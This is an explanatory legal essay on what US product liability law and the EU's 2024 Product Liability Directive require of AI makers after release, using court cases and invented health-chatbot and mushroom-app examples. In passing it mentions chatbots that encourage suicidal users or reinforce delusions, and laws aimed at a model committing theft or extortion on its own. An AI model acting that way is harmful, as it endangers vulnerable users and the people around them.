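# Duties of AI makers after sale: monitoring, warning, updating and recall

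## Why product liability looks to the moment of sale, and how AI strains that rule

Product liability law decides when the maker or seller of a product must pay for an injury the product causes. In the United States, most of it is state law that judges have developed case by case. Under the point-of-sale rule, a court judges a product as it was when the maker sold or first supplied it. Anything the law requires of the maker afterwards, such as warning about a danger discovered in the third year of use, is a post-sale duty. The point-of-sale rule fits AI systems awkwardly because a chatbot may run on a different model in December than it did in June, and the company that made it has controlled it throughout.

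### Negligence, strict liability and defect

An injured person can sue a manufacturer on two main grounds, negligence and strict liability. For negligence, the person must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Strict liability applies however careful the maker was, but the person must show that the product had a defect, meaning that it lacked the safety the law requires, and that the defect caused the injury.

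Both grounds are fairly recent. In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a product could usually sue only a seller with whom they had a contract, so the driver of a faulty car could have sued the dealer but not the manufacturer. The law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, links the end of that limit to the automobile. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let an injured driver sue the manufacturer directly for negligence. Strict liability followed in the middle of the century, with mass production. Judges reasoned that the maker was best placed to test for faults and could spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices, while a victim could hardly prove what had gone wrong inside the factory. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries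 of US law, included strict liability in its Restatement (Second) of Torts. The test was whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

The typical case at that time was a soda bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. Lawyers call this a manufacturing defect, meaning that the item departs from its own design. Later plaintiffs increasingly complained about products that were built as designed. They alleged a design defect, which is a fault in the design itself, or a warning defect, which is a failure to tell users about a risk they would not see for themselves. In these cases, courts backed away from liability without fault. Most now weigh a design's risks against its benefits and judge warnings by what was reasonable. The Institute's 1998 summary, the Third Restatement, went further and required the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design,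 but many courts have not adopted this requirement.

Strict product liability is therefore less strict than its name suggests. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan regards the usual tests for design and warnings as close to negligence in substance. That matters for AI because complaints about a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user will mostly concern its design or the lack of a warning, not a manufacturing flaw such as a hairline crack.

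### Why the clock stops at the sale

Under the Third Restatement, a product is defective if it had one of these three faults "at the time of sale or distribution". The reason is easy to infer for physical goods. Once a ladder leaves the shop, its maker does not know who owns it, whether it has stood in the rain for ten years, or whether somebody has sawn off a rung, and cannot inspect or repair it. Strict liability for the ladder's later condition would make the maker pay for what strangers did to it, so the 1965 Restatement covered only products that reached the user without substantial change.

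The rule also guards against hindsight. Designers improve their products, and if courts judged a 1970 car by what engineers knew in 1990, each safety improvement would make older models defective. Judging a product as of the date it was sold protects the maker from this and gives the jury a definite object to examine.

Some products, such as drugs, never fitted the rule well, because people learn more about their risks after sale even though the product itself stays the same. A drug goes through clinical trials before approval, but Sharkey notes that new evidence of risk is almost certain to appear once a larger and more varied population takes it. Makers of brand-name drugs must therefore keep monitoring the drugs' risks after approval, and federal rules require them to revise the label as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a serious hazard.

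### What AI changes

An AI product can also change after sale. The provider may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust a safety filter, and some systems adapt by themselves to the data they meet in use. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024), an essay on medical devices, argues that product liability is more adaptable than some critics think when they conclude that it cannot cope with technology that learns after release. It proposes drug regulation as the model for handling risks that emerge late. The argument is persuasive for new knowledge about a product but weaker for new behaviour, because a drug's molecule stays the same, whereas a retrained model is no longer quite the one the provider tested.

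Wide use also exposes risks that testing misses. Before release, a developer can pay people to attack its model and look for faults, but these testers will not reproduce every long conversation with every lonely or delusional user. Sharkey argues that developers who do and document such testing cannot then disown the serious risks that appear once the public starts using the model.

A hosted AI model differs from a ladder most sharply in how much control its maker keeps after sale. The model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can log what people ask and what the model answers. It can also change the model for everyone overnight, or switch it off. The two reasons for judging a product as of the moment of sale, that the maker can no longer observe it and can no longer control it, therefore don't apply to a hosted model.

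In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit over the death of a teenager, OpenAI said in its defence that it did "thorough safety testing before and after releasing each model" and updated the model accordingly, as Ramakrishnan records. This does not concede a legal duty, but a company that offers its conduct after release as proof of its care will find it harder to argue that a court should look only at the day of release.

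It is not obvious when a hosted model is "sold". If a subscriber signs up in January and is harmed in June, the relevant moment could be the sign-up, the last update, or the conversation itself. If it is the conversation, the provider supplies the product anew each time, and the point-of-sale rule would cover much of what looks like post-sale conduct. But it would not help a user who was injured before the fix, or one who needed a warning about past conversations.

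An open-weight model is much more like the ladder. Its developer publishes the model's "weights" (the numbers set by training), and anyone may download, run and alter them. The developer ordinarily sees none of that use and has no access to users' copies. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If anything, the developer has less control than a ladder maker, because users can make many more copies of the model and remove the safeguards from them.

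### Four duties, and two ways to enforce them

Suppose a chatbot turns out, some months after release, to reinforce certain users' delusions in very long conversations. The law might require four distinct things of its provider.

- **To monitor:** to look for such trouble, by studying complaints, usage records and outside research.
- **To warn:** to tell users, or the businesses that build on the model, what it has found.
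- **To update:** to change the model or its safeguards so that the danger shrinks. The equivalent for physical goods is a retrofit, a fix or upgrade to a product already in users' hands.
- **To recall:** to take the product out of use, or call it in for repair, because it is unsafe. For a hosted model this amounts to withdrawing it.

A court could impose one of these duties without the others, for example by holding that a maker had to warn about a danger but not to fix it. How hard each duty is to meet also depends on how the developer released the model. The provider of a hosted model can update or withdraw it directly, while the developer of an open-weight model can follow public reports and issue warnings but cannot recall the copies already released.

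Who enforces the duty matters just as much. Regulators can act before anybody is hurt, while a lawsuit comes after an injury and usually results in money for the person injured. US statutes let the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursue recalls of consumer goods, and the federal highway safety agency can require them for cars. A company may break a reporting rule without owing any victim anything, or satisfy its regulator and still lose in front of a jury. Sharkey wants both regulation and lawsuits for AI, with lawsuits producing information about risks while regulators work out what to require. Ramakrishnan, who calls the advance regulation of general-purpose models "anemic", expects tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence and product liability) to be the main legal check on AI makers in the meantime.

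### Is software a product?

In the United States, a strict liability claim over AI faces the threshold objection that AI may not be a product. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things when they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Courts long read the term narrowly, excluding services and ideas. Sharkey's example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which readers of a mushroom encyclopedia became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked. The federal appeals court accepted that a book's paper and print may be a product but held that its ideas and expression are not. It was willing to treat aeronautical charts as products. Software fell in between, with some support for classifying mass-market programs as goods and custom-written ones as services.

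Social media litigation reopened the question of whether software is a product. In 2023 a California state judge held that the platforms were not products, reasoning that product liability presupposes "a static thing" and that each user gets a different feed. The same year a federal judge in California compared each disputed feature of the platforms with tangible property and let many of the claims proceed. In a July 2025 survey of the case law, the defence lawyers Segura and Lanphear found other courts that treat an entire app as the product, and some that separate an app's design from its content.

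The dispute reached generative AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son Sewell died by suicide. He had been talking to invented characters on an app called Character A.I. The defendants argued that the app was a service. In May 2025, a federal district court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including those for product liability.

The court accepted that ideas and words are generally not products, but it distinguished them from the medium that delivers them, and relied on an earlier Florida ruling that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product. In her complaint, Garcia objected both to some of what the characters had said and to the app's design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report trouble or block indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful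 conversations were possible only because of these alleged design faults, so it treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. It also allowed the claims for failure to warn and for Google's liability as a component maker to proceed. At that stage, it declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

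Design will be hard to separate from expression, because a language model's design produces its words, and "human mannerisms" could count as either. The ruling also carries little formal weight. It came from a trial court, which at that stage had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The court refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026), and the parties then settled before any decision on the merits. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) treats the product question as still open.

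Events in 2026 have left open whether product liability covers chatbots. In February a California court brought together suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, twelve by the National Law Review's count. McWaters and Stubblefield see the proceeding's title, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), as a sign that judges are becoming more receptive to the theory. The title is weak evidence of that, because a coordination order decides where the cases proceed without ruling on their merits. Defendants still dispute the theory. In May Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suited to product liability, as Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reported. In October OpenAI told a federal court in Florida, in three suits over the 2025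 shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Google's argument uses the same "static thing" reasoning. AI's ability to change after sale makes the point-of-sale rule look out of date, but it also serves as a reason to keep AI outside product liability altogether. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive rules out this argument by counting software as a product.

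### Why negligence depends less on the answer

Negligence concerns a company's conduct, so a claim can proceed even if what the company made is not legally a product. A California judge held that social media platforms were not products but let the negligence claims against them proceed. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms.

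An Ohio case shows the same division. In 2019, a driver who was switching between the Uber and Lyft apps rear-ended another car, injuring Edward Deditch, who sued both companies. Lyft argued that the state's product liability statute had abolished his claim, but agreed that its app was not a "product" under that statute. The federal judge doubted Lyft's argument because the statute did not appear to abolish negligence claims over the design of things that are not products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Lyft Car-Crash Liability Question Sent to Ohio Justices* (2025). He asked the Ohio Supreme Court to decide, but in January 2026 it declined by four votes to three, according to Bloomberg Law's *Split Ohio High Court Won't Intervene in Uber, Lyft Lawsuit* (2026).

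Negligence also covers conduct that product liability would miss even if every court agreed that AI models are products. Product liability requires a commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan discusses cases without one, such as when a thief steals a model that its developer stored carelessly, or a model hurts someone while its developer is using it in-house. Product liability arguably applies to open-weight models that a developer released for free to gain a commercial advantage, but almost certainly doesn't if the developer had no such motive. The general duty to take reasonable care covers all of these cases unless a court makes an exception.

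The duty of reasonable care also does not automatically end at the sale. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case that Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it introduces, or continues to supply, a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. But a plaintiff must show what the company should have done differently and that doing it would have prevented the injury. This is hard when nobody can say exactly how another month of testing would have changed a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan expects courts to ease that burden where the evidence of carelessness is strong, as they have done for other products.

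The American Law Institute also launched a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, to draft principles that courts may choose to follow. Mark Geistfeld of New York University was its reporter, or lead drafter, in July 2026. For now, a judge with an AI case has the 1998 Restatement, whose definition of a product starts with tangible goods, and scattered rulings about apps.

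## The duty to monitor an AI product and warn of new dangers in US law

The Third Restatement departs from the point-of-sale rule in its section 10, which deals with warnings after sale. A business that sells or distributes products is liable for harm if it failed to give a later warning that a reasonable person in its position would have given. Such a person would warn if all four of these conditions hold:

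1. The seller knows, or "reasonably should know", of a substantial danger that the product will injure people or damage property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The duty applies even if the product had no defect when it was sold, so a maker who did nothing wrong then can become liable by failing to warn later. Before a jury hears the claim, the judge must find some evidence that every condition is met.

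Section 10 contains no separate duty to monitor. Monitoring still matters because the section applies to dangers a maker "reasonably should know" about, so a maker cannot plead ignorance of a danger that a reasonable maker would have noticed. But a plaintiff cannot sue under section 10 merely because a company failed to monitor, and must have suffered an injury that a warning would have prevented.

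### Why the Restatement expects little monitoring

In its comments on section 10, the American Law Institute called constant monitoring of products in the field "usually too burdensome". *Proximity-Driven Liability* (Bryant Walker Smith, 2013) also quotes the Institute as saying that warning past customers can be "difficult" and "daunting" and is "invariably costly", and that a duty to warn of every risk could be "crushing".

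This was fair for most twentieth-century goods. In a 1979 case about a sausage-stuffing machine, Wisconsin's highest court accepted a duty to warn, but thought it unreasonable to make the manufacturers of fans, snowblowers and lawn mowers trace every unit and send yearly warnings for 35 years. The maker of a lawn mower normally hears about a danger only when somebody reports an accident.

### How the states divide

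More than thirty states had adopted some form of post-sale duty by 2007, according to a count that Smith quotes, but they differ about when it arises. The Kansas Supreme Court's much-discussed ruling in favour of the duty, *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.* (1993), predates section 10. Ryan Patton's father bought a farm cultivator in 1977 that was 28 feet wide, with two hydraulic wings that fold upright. In 1990 Patton stood under a raised wing and pulled out its lock pin, and the wing fell on him. The manufacturer, Wil-Rich, had known of no such accidents when it sold the machine, but it had learned of several since 1983. A competitor, Deere, began a mandatory safety programme for similar cultivators in 1983. A Wil-Rich vice president who later heard of the programme thought that not doing the same was an acceptable risk.

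The court held that a manufacturer must take reasonable steps to warn buyers it can readily identify or trace once it knows or should know of a life-threatening hazard. It based this duty on negligence rather than strict liability and listed eight factors for judging reasonableness, including the likely harm, the number of people affected and the cost of finding them. A warning to dealers may sometimes suffice. The Kansas duty is narrower than the one in section 10 because it covers only defects that existed but were unforeseeable when the manufacturer made the product. The court also refused to require manufacturers to fix or recall products.

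Illinois, by contrast, imposes no duty to warn about a defect first discovered after the product has left the maker's control, though a maker that knew or should have known of a hazard at the time of manufacture has a continuing duty to warn. The Illinois Supreme Court applied this rule in *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011). The plaintiffs argued that objects in the trunk of a 1993 Lincoln Town Car had punctured its fuel tank in a crash. A decade after the sale, Ford had developed a protective trunk liner and packing advice for police cars built on the same platform, and it told police fleets about them but not private owners. The jury, using an instruction that followed section 10 almost word for word, found against Ford. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the verdict, which the National Law Review put at $43 million. The court left open whether it might adopt section 10 in a later case,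 but said this claim would have failed under section 10 anyway because the plaintiffs had given the jury no evidence that Ford could identify and reach the owners.

In many states the highest court has not decided whether to recognise the duty in section 10. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a federal district court in New Hampshire considered the case of a man who was seriously hurt when he fell from the back of a golf car. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had written to the manufacturer, Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the letter on inside the company. The judge predicted that New Hampshire's Supreme Court would recognise the duty as a form of strict product liability, and allowed the plaintiffs to present their evidence at trial.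 Whether the jury would be instructed on the duty still depended on the strength of that evidence. The prediction does not bind New Hampshire's state courts.

New Jersey's statutory duty to warn covers dangers that a maker discovers, or reasonably should discover, after sale. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* (2016) describes a case closely relevant to products with user accounts. A man bought a 1965 snow thrower at a garage sale in 1986 and asked the manufacturer for information about it. The company sent him the 1965 manuals but not its newer, more explicit warnings about hidden blades, which later severed his teenage son's fingers. The state's appeals court dismissed the usual concern about tracing owners because this owner had written to the company.

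### What changes when products stay connected

Smith argued in 2013, mainly about cars, that sellers now know far more about their products, and have far more access to and control over them, than the Restatement's drafters assumed. He considered each condition of section 10 in turn.

Smith points out that many companies already do the constant monitoring that the Institute thought too burdensome. Customers also complain in public, so a company may have to make an effort *not* to learn of a danger. Leases, service contracts, loyalty programmes and licence agreements give the seller a continuing relationship with users, including people who never bought the product themselves, which makes users easier to identify. Some products can display the warning themselves. Cheap communication also reduces the burden of warning, at least if courts do not count the loss of privacy as part of that burden.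 Smith concedes that reaching the last few people may stay expensive. He expects courts to disagree about the legal consequences when the seller warned most users but not the one who was hurt.

Smith is most convincing about identifying and reaching people. His point about knowledge needs more care, because a company can store data without understanding it, a difficulty he recognises elsewhere in the article. Criminal courts have sometimes treated the combined knowledge of a company's employees as the company's own, but it is much less clear that a company "knows" what is in records nobody has read.

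Connection also makes it harder for makers to rely on the Illinois rule, which protects them from duties over dangers discovered after a product has left their control. Peck argues in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* that a product never really leaves its maker's control if the maker updates and monitors it remotely. Peck is discussing which courts may hear a case, but the argument also applies to the Illinois rule, because the provider of a hosted model would struggle to identify when its control ended.

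### An invented example: the health chatbot

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot on its own servers, with 2 million users. Eight months after release, its logs show that the chatbot has given a dangerously wrong dose of a medicine to 1 user in 100,000, which is 20 people. (The company and the numbers are invented.)

**Knowledge.** The company knows about the problem from the day an employee recognises the pattern. The error is rare, but an overdose can kill, and a court would weigh severity along with frequency. It is harder to decide whether the company should have known sooner. Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed the problem. If staff had read the conversations of 10,000 users picked at random, the chance of including even one of the 20 would have been just under 10 percent. A search limited to conversations about doses would have been far more likely to find the error,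 and a jury might well think that anyone offering health advice to millions should run one.

**Identification.** The maker can trace the logs to 20 accounts. Like the snow thrower's owner, these users have made themselves known, and they presumably believe the dose is right. However, the account holder may not be the patient; for example, a parent may have asked on behalf of a child.

**Communication.** The company can email users and show a notice in the app the same day. Users can act on the warning by checking the dose with a pharmacist. Those who have stopped using the app and changed their email address may never see the warning.

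**Burden.** Writing to 20 people costs almost nothing. Writing to all 2 million is cheap too, but it would warn 1,999,980 people about an error they never received, and some might stop taking a correct dose. A sensible company would contact the 20 directly and send a more careful notice to everyone who had asked about the same medicine.

In a state that follows section 10, a user harmed after the company stayed silent should be able to take the case to a jury if the court accepts the chatbot as a product. But a user who took the overdose in the second month cannot rely on a duty that arose in the eighth, unless the company should have spotted the danger by the second month. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference, though Ramakrishnan notes that courts often presume people would have heeded an adequate warning.

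In Kansas the claim would be harder to make if an update in the sixth month caused the fault, because the Kansas duty covers only defects present from the start. The plaintiff would have to argue that each update is a new product for this purpose. In Illinois the company would argue that it discovered the danger after sale, and the plaintiff would answer that the chatbot never left the company's control.

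Now suppose that the company has also released the model with open weights, and a stranger's app runs a copy that makes the same dosing error. The company can still learn of the danger from its own logs, since the two versions share their weights. A developer with no hosted version would have to rely on outside reports. But the company does not know who is using the copy. It may be able to identify some businesses that downloaded the model, and it can post a notice on the download page, but hardly any patients will read it. It also cannot be sure that the copy still behaves the same way, because the app's developer may have retrained it.

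A patient's claim against the model's developer would therefore probably fail on the requirements that the developer be able to identify the people at risk and communicate a warning to them, even though the company knew of the danger and a public notice would have cost it little. A claim that the company should have warned the app's developer is stronger, if that business was a registered customer. Under Kansas law, a warning to a dealer can suffice when the maker has no practical way to reach the end user.

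### What the current lawsuits allege

Plaintiffs in chatbot cases already bring claims for failure to warn, and the court in *Garcia* let one proceed. But the allegations that Ramakrishnan draws from the suits against OpenAI concern the launch. The complaint in *Raine* alleges that chief executive Sam Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day. It alleges that this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. Several other complaints over suicides and killings make similar allegations, and one also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut its testing short.

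If true, these facts would help to show that OpenAI was careless before release. A claim that it failed to warn after sale instead needs evidence of what OpenAI learned from users after May 2024, when it learned it, and whom it told. Because OpenAI's defence relies on its safety testing after release, plaintiffs have a reason to ask what that testing found.

### When the product changes without notice

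A warning about a dosing error is useful only while the chatbot keeps making that error. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines how system updates affect users. "Update opacity" means that even expert users cannot say why the current version of a model answers the same input differently from an earlier version. Regular users learn by experience when to trust a system and how to read its alerts. If the maker updates it without telling them, they keep habits that suited the old version.

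Suppose the invented chatbot has always told people to see a pharmacist before combining two particular drugs, and an update in the tenth month removes that advice. A long-standing user who has come to treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear is now in more danger than a new user. The usual warning that AI makes mistakes was there before the update, so it doesn't help that user notice the change.

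Announcing every change would not solve this either, because people would stop reading. Ferrario and Hatherley also point out that information about a change can be useless, for instance if it is in technical documents that a doctor has no time to open during an emergency. They propose telling users about a change when it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. That seems right in principle, but somebody has to set the threshold, and the people who most need to know will differ between updates.

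Section 10 fits these cases poorly. It covers risks that the seller knows or should know about, and a company that never compared the new model's answers with the old one's may not realise that it has created a risk. A court could respond that anyone who changes a health product should check the effects. Even if the duty applied, a warning would leave users to work around a fault that the provider could often remove by restoring the earlier behaviour.

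### Does liability reward ignorance?

Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits gives AI companies a reason not to investigate their own products. A company that studies a danger may later cite its diligence as proof of care, but plaintiffs can use the same records to show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Proof of knowledge also exposes the company to punitive damages on top of compensation. The worry applies to other industries too, but US statutes let regulators demand testing or disclosure from the makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, and Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI. Recent California and New York laws fill only part of the gap. As he describes them, they require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols against dangers very different from a wrong dose of medicine, such as a model committing theft or extortion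 on its own.

The incentive could also affect how a company releases a model. In Ramakrishnan's example of a cyberattack, the provider's logs may prove that the attacker used a hosted model, but victims may never be able to show which model was involved if the attacker used an open-weight copy. A developer worried only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to release open weights, even though this is riskier. Under negligence law, it would also have to consider the chance that a jury finds the release itself careless.

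One reply is that ignorance is a weak defense when the test is what a company *should* have known. Section 10, the Kansas ruling and New Jersey's statute all use some version of that test. This only partly removes the incentive to avoid looking for dangers. A company that fails to find a danger it should have found mainly faces compensation, while one that finds a danger and hides it can face punitive damages as well. It is also easier for a plaintiff to prove what a company's memo said than what the company would have found if it had looked.

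Smith discusses a stricter doctrine, willful blindness, under which a court treats deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual knowledge. The US Supreme Court has applied it to patent infringement, and Smith suggests it could matter in tort cases. But he accepts that declining to collect or analyse some data can be reasonable and even desirable. A company that deletes its health chatbot's conversations after a week may be protecting its users or itself, and the deletion removes the logs that would show which.

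Rules of evidence can also make it less risky for makers to be open about dangers. A Kansas statute bars plaintiffs, with some exceptions, from using a maker's later safety improvements against it, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. In *Patton*, the manufacturer tried to use this statute to keep out evidence of the accidents it had learned about. The court refused because the company had made no improvements and given no warning.

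The objection therefore seems stronger against monitoring than against warning. Once a company knows of a danger, staying silent is riskier than warning, because any later victim can cite that silence against it. The temptation not to look for dangers comes earlier, when managers decide whether to fund the search. For a hosted model, this temptation may be weaker than Ramakrishnan fears, since a provider has commercial reasons to study how people use its product and will come across some dangers along the way, though not necessarily an error that affects 20 people in 2 million.

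Ramakrishnan thinks that switching from negligence to strict liability would not remove the temptation, because evidence of harm is even more expensive to a product's maker when the victim need not prove carelessness. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that injures somebody and either failed to discover and disclose the incident or took no reasonable steps to do so. Another option is extra damages for a developer that employed no independent investigators. Mandatory reporting goes further by requiring disclosure whether or not anybody sues. The EU already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Because a reporting rule alone covers only the incidents a company has noticed, Ramakrishnan also wants the law to require developers to investigate, and to empower officials or independent firms to check that they do.

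## Missing updates and continuing control under the EU Product Liability Directive

US courts that recognise a post-sale duty mostly keep the point-of-sale rule and add a duty to warn. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or "the Directive", a court can instead judge a product as of the day it left its maker's control, and that control lasts as long as the maker can update the product.

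The Directive replaces a 1985 law and keeps its basic rule of strict liability. EU directives work through national statutes, so someone hurt in Munich would sue under German law. Member states may not make their versions stricter or more lenient, apart from a few options listed in the Directive.

### How a court would apply it

Article 4(1) counts software as a product. The Directive's recitals, the numbered explanations at its start, guide courts without binding them. According to Recital 13, software is a product whether it sits on a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems are treated as manufacturers. A company therefore cannot avoid the Directive by calling its hosted chatbot a service.

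An AI company could still make the narrower argument that a chatbot's bad advice is "information", which recital 13 excludes, giving the content of an e-book as an example. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health columnist had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. But recital 13 also describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and running the software produces the chatbot's answer. The better reading therefore seems to be that the exclusion doesn't cover a chatbot's advice, though courts have yet to apply the new text.

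Under Article 4(5), a maker has control of a product if it supplies or consents to updates, components or modifications, or if it is merely able to supply updates. A company that has stopped supporting an old model therefore still controls it if it could send a fix. The provider of a hosted model stays in control until it switches the model off.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any ability of the product to keep learning after release. Under Article 7(2)(e), the relevant date for judging safety is the day of release or, if the maker kept control, the day that control ended. This rule is hard to apply to hosted AI, because a chatbot is usually still under its provider's control when it hurts somebody. The sensible solution is to judge the chatbot's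 safety at the time of the injury, but this is not explicit in the Directive. Article 7(3) gives makers some protection against hindsight, because a better version or an update does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

The maker then has two important defences. Under Article 11(1)(c), it escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist at release. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect is due to any of the following, provided it was within the manufacturer's control:

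- a digital service that the product needs in order to work;
- software, including updates;
- a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety";
- a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough that EU law treats the result as a new product.

The other defence, in Article 11(1)(e), covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The 1985 law fixed that time at release. The new wording refers to release "or" the period of control, so a maker might try to pick whichever suits it. Recital 52 weighs against allowing that choice, since it mentions only the period of control. It also measures discoverability by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not by what the company knew. A company therefore gains nothing under this defence by declining to look for dangers, whereas the worry about US law was that it might.

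According to recital 51, however, the Directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades for a product". Nobody can use it to demand a patch, and no regulator can fine a company under it for failing to send one, but the company must pay compensation if the missing patch leads to an injury.

### An invented example: the mushroom app

Suppose a company releases an app in February 2027 that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs and labels them edible or poisonous. The AI model runs on the user's phone, and the company can send updates. In May a phone maker changes how its cameras process colour. From June, anyone who tests the app on those phones can discover that it labels some young death caps as edible. The company sends no patch. In November a man in Bavaria trusts the app, eats a death cap and suffers liver damage.

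The app is software that the company could have updated on the day of the injury, so the company still controlled it. A court would almost certainly find that people are entitled to expect a mushroom app not to recommend death caps. A disclaimer in the terms of use would not protect the company, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and Article 15 bars contracts from limiting liability to the injured person.

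The company's best argument is that the app worked in February and that somebody else changed the cameras. This could well have succeeded under the 1985 law, but it now fails because the defect is due to the lack of an update that the company could have sent.

Suppose instead that the fault was in the model from the start, but could not be discovered until June. The company could not argue that the defect arose later. It would have to rely on the defence for undiscoverable defects, which would fail because the fault became discoverable while the app was still under the company's control. If the man had eaten the mushroom in April, the company might win.

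However, "discoverable" may be a demanding standard for AI. If someone could have found the fault in February by photographing more mushrooms, a claimant would argue that it was discoverable then, even if nobody had looked. The company would reply that no tester can try every photograph. The Directive does not settle how much testing to assume when deciding what knowledge was "accessible".

The Directive also contains no grace period. A US jury would ask whether the company acted reasonably quickly once it learned of the danger, but under the Directive, working quickly on a patch is not a defence if the injury happens before the patch is finished.

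**The user refuses the patch.** Suppose the company sends a patch in July and the man keeps dismissing it. Recital 51 excludes liability for a missing update when installation is beyond the maker's control, for example when the owner does not install it. That should protect the company if the cameras caused the problem. It helps less if the app was faulty from the start, because the claim then doesn't depend on a missing update. The company would have to argue that the man was partly to blame, in which case Article 13 allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation. A provider of a hosted model can rarely make either argument, because its users cannot decline an update.

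**The model is open-weight.** Suppose the developer only published the model's weights, and another business built the app. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the developer is a hobbyist, the man can still sue the app's maker, which is liable for defective components it builds in. But a company that gives a model away as part of its business is not exempt just because the model is free. A licence that restricts who may use the model could also take it outside recital 14's description of open-source software.

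It is uncertain whether a commercial developer keeps control of open weights. Publishing a corrected version seems to count as "supplying" an update, even if nobody installs it. The fairest reading is probably that a developer is protected if others ignore a fix it published, but not if it never published one. If so, the Directive would go further than the US duty to warn, which usually depends on whether the developer can identify and contact the people at risk. A business that substantially modifies the model and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer itself, but it is not liable if it proves that the damage came from a part it did not change.

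**An update changes the product.** In August 2027 the company adds wild herbs to the app, with instructions for using them as remedies. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial under Article 4(18) if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. The herb update probably qualifies. If so, the modified app counts as supplied on the day of the change under recital 40. The same applies when an AI system substantially changes itself through continuous learning.

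The date matters because Article 17 ends the right to compensation ten years after release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, unless the victim has already sued. A substantial modification restarts the period, so victims could bring claims over the modified app until August 2037 instead of February 2037. Smaller updates do not restart it. If a court treats the app as a single product first released in February 2027, a minor but faulty update in March 2037 could injure somebody who has no claim under the Directive, even though the company still fully controls the app. That result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Directive, and a claimant would argue that the company supplies a new product with each download or version.

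### Safety updates or security updates?

The mushroom app had no security flaw and nobody hacked it, so a company might argue that the rule on missing updates does not apply. Recital 51 is mostly about cybersecurity. It refers to updates needed "to address cybersecurity vulnerabilities and maintain the safety of the product", and later to "software security updates". On a narrow reading, a maker is liable for failing to fix a security vulnerability, but not for failing to fix a chatbot that encourages delusions.

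The wider reading is stronger. Article 11(2)(c) refers to safety without mentioning cybersecurity, and a recital cannot narrow the wording of an article. Under Recital 32, makers are also expected to design software to prevent "hazardous product behaviour". The German text does not support the narrow reading, because *Sicherheit* means both safety and security.

The dispute may matter less than it appears to. If a chatbot behaved dangerously from the start, its maker cannot claim that the defect arose later, so the claimant does not need the rule on missing updates. If an update or further learning made it dangerous, the separate rule on software removes that defence. The missing-update rule matters most where the software stays the same and the world changes, as with the new phone cameras. AI companies will face such cases when, for example, users find a new way around a safety filter, or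 a drug's recommended dose changes and the model keeps giving the old one.

### What the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for suits over companion chatbots. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, so someone who loses their pension because of a chatbot, or whom a chatbot rejects for a job because of their age, would have to rely on other law.

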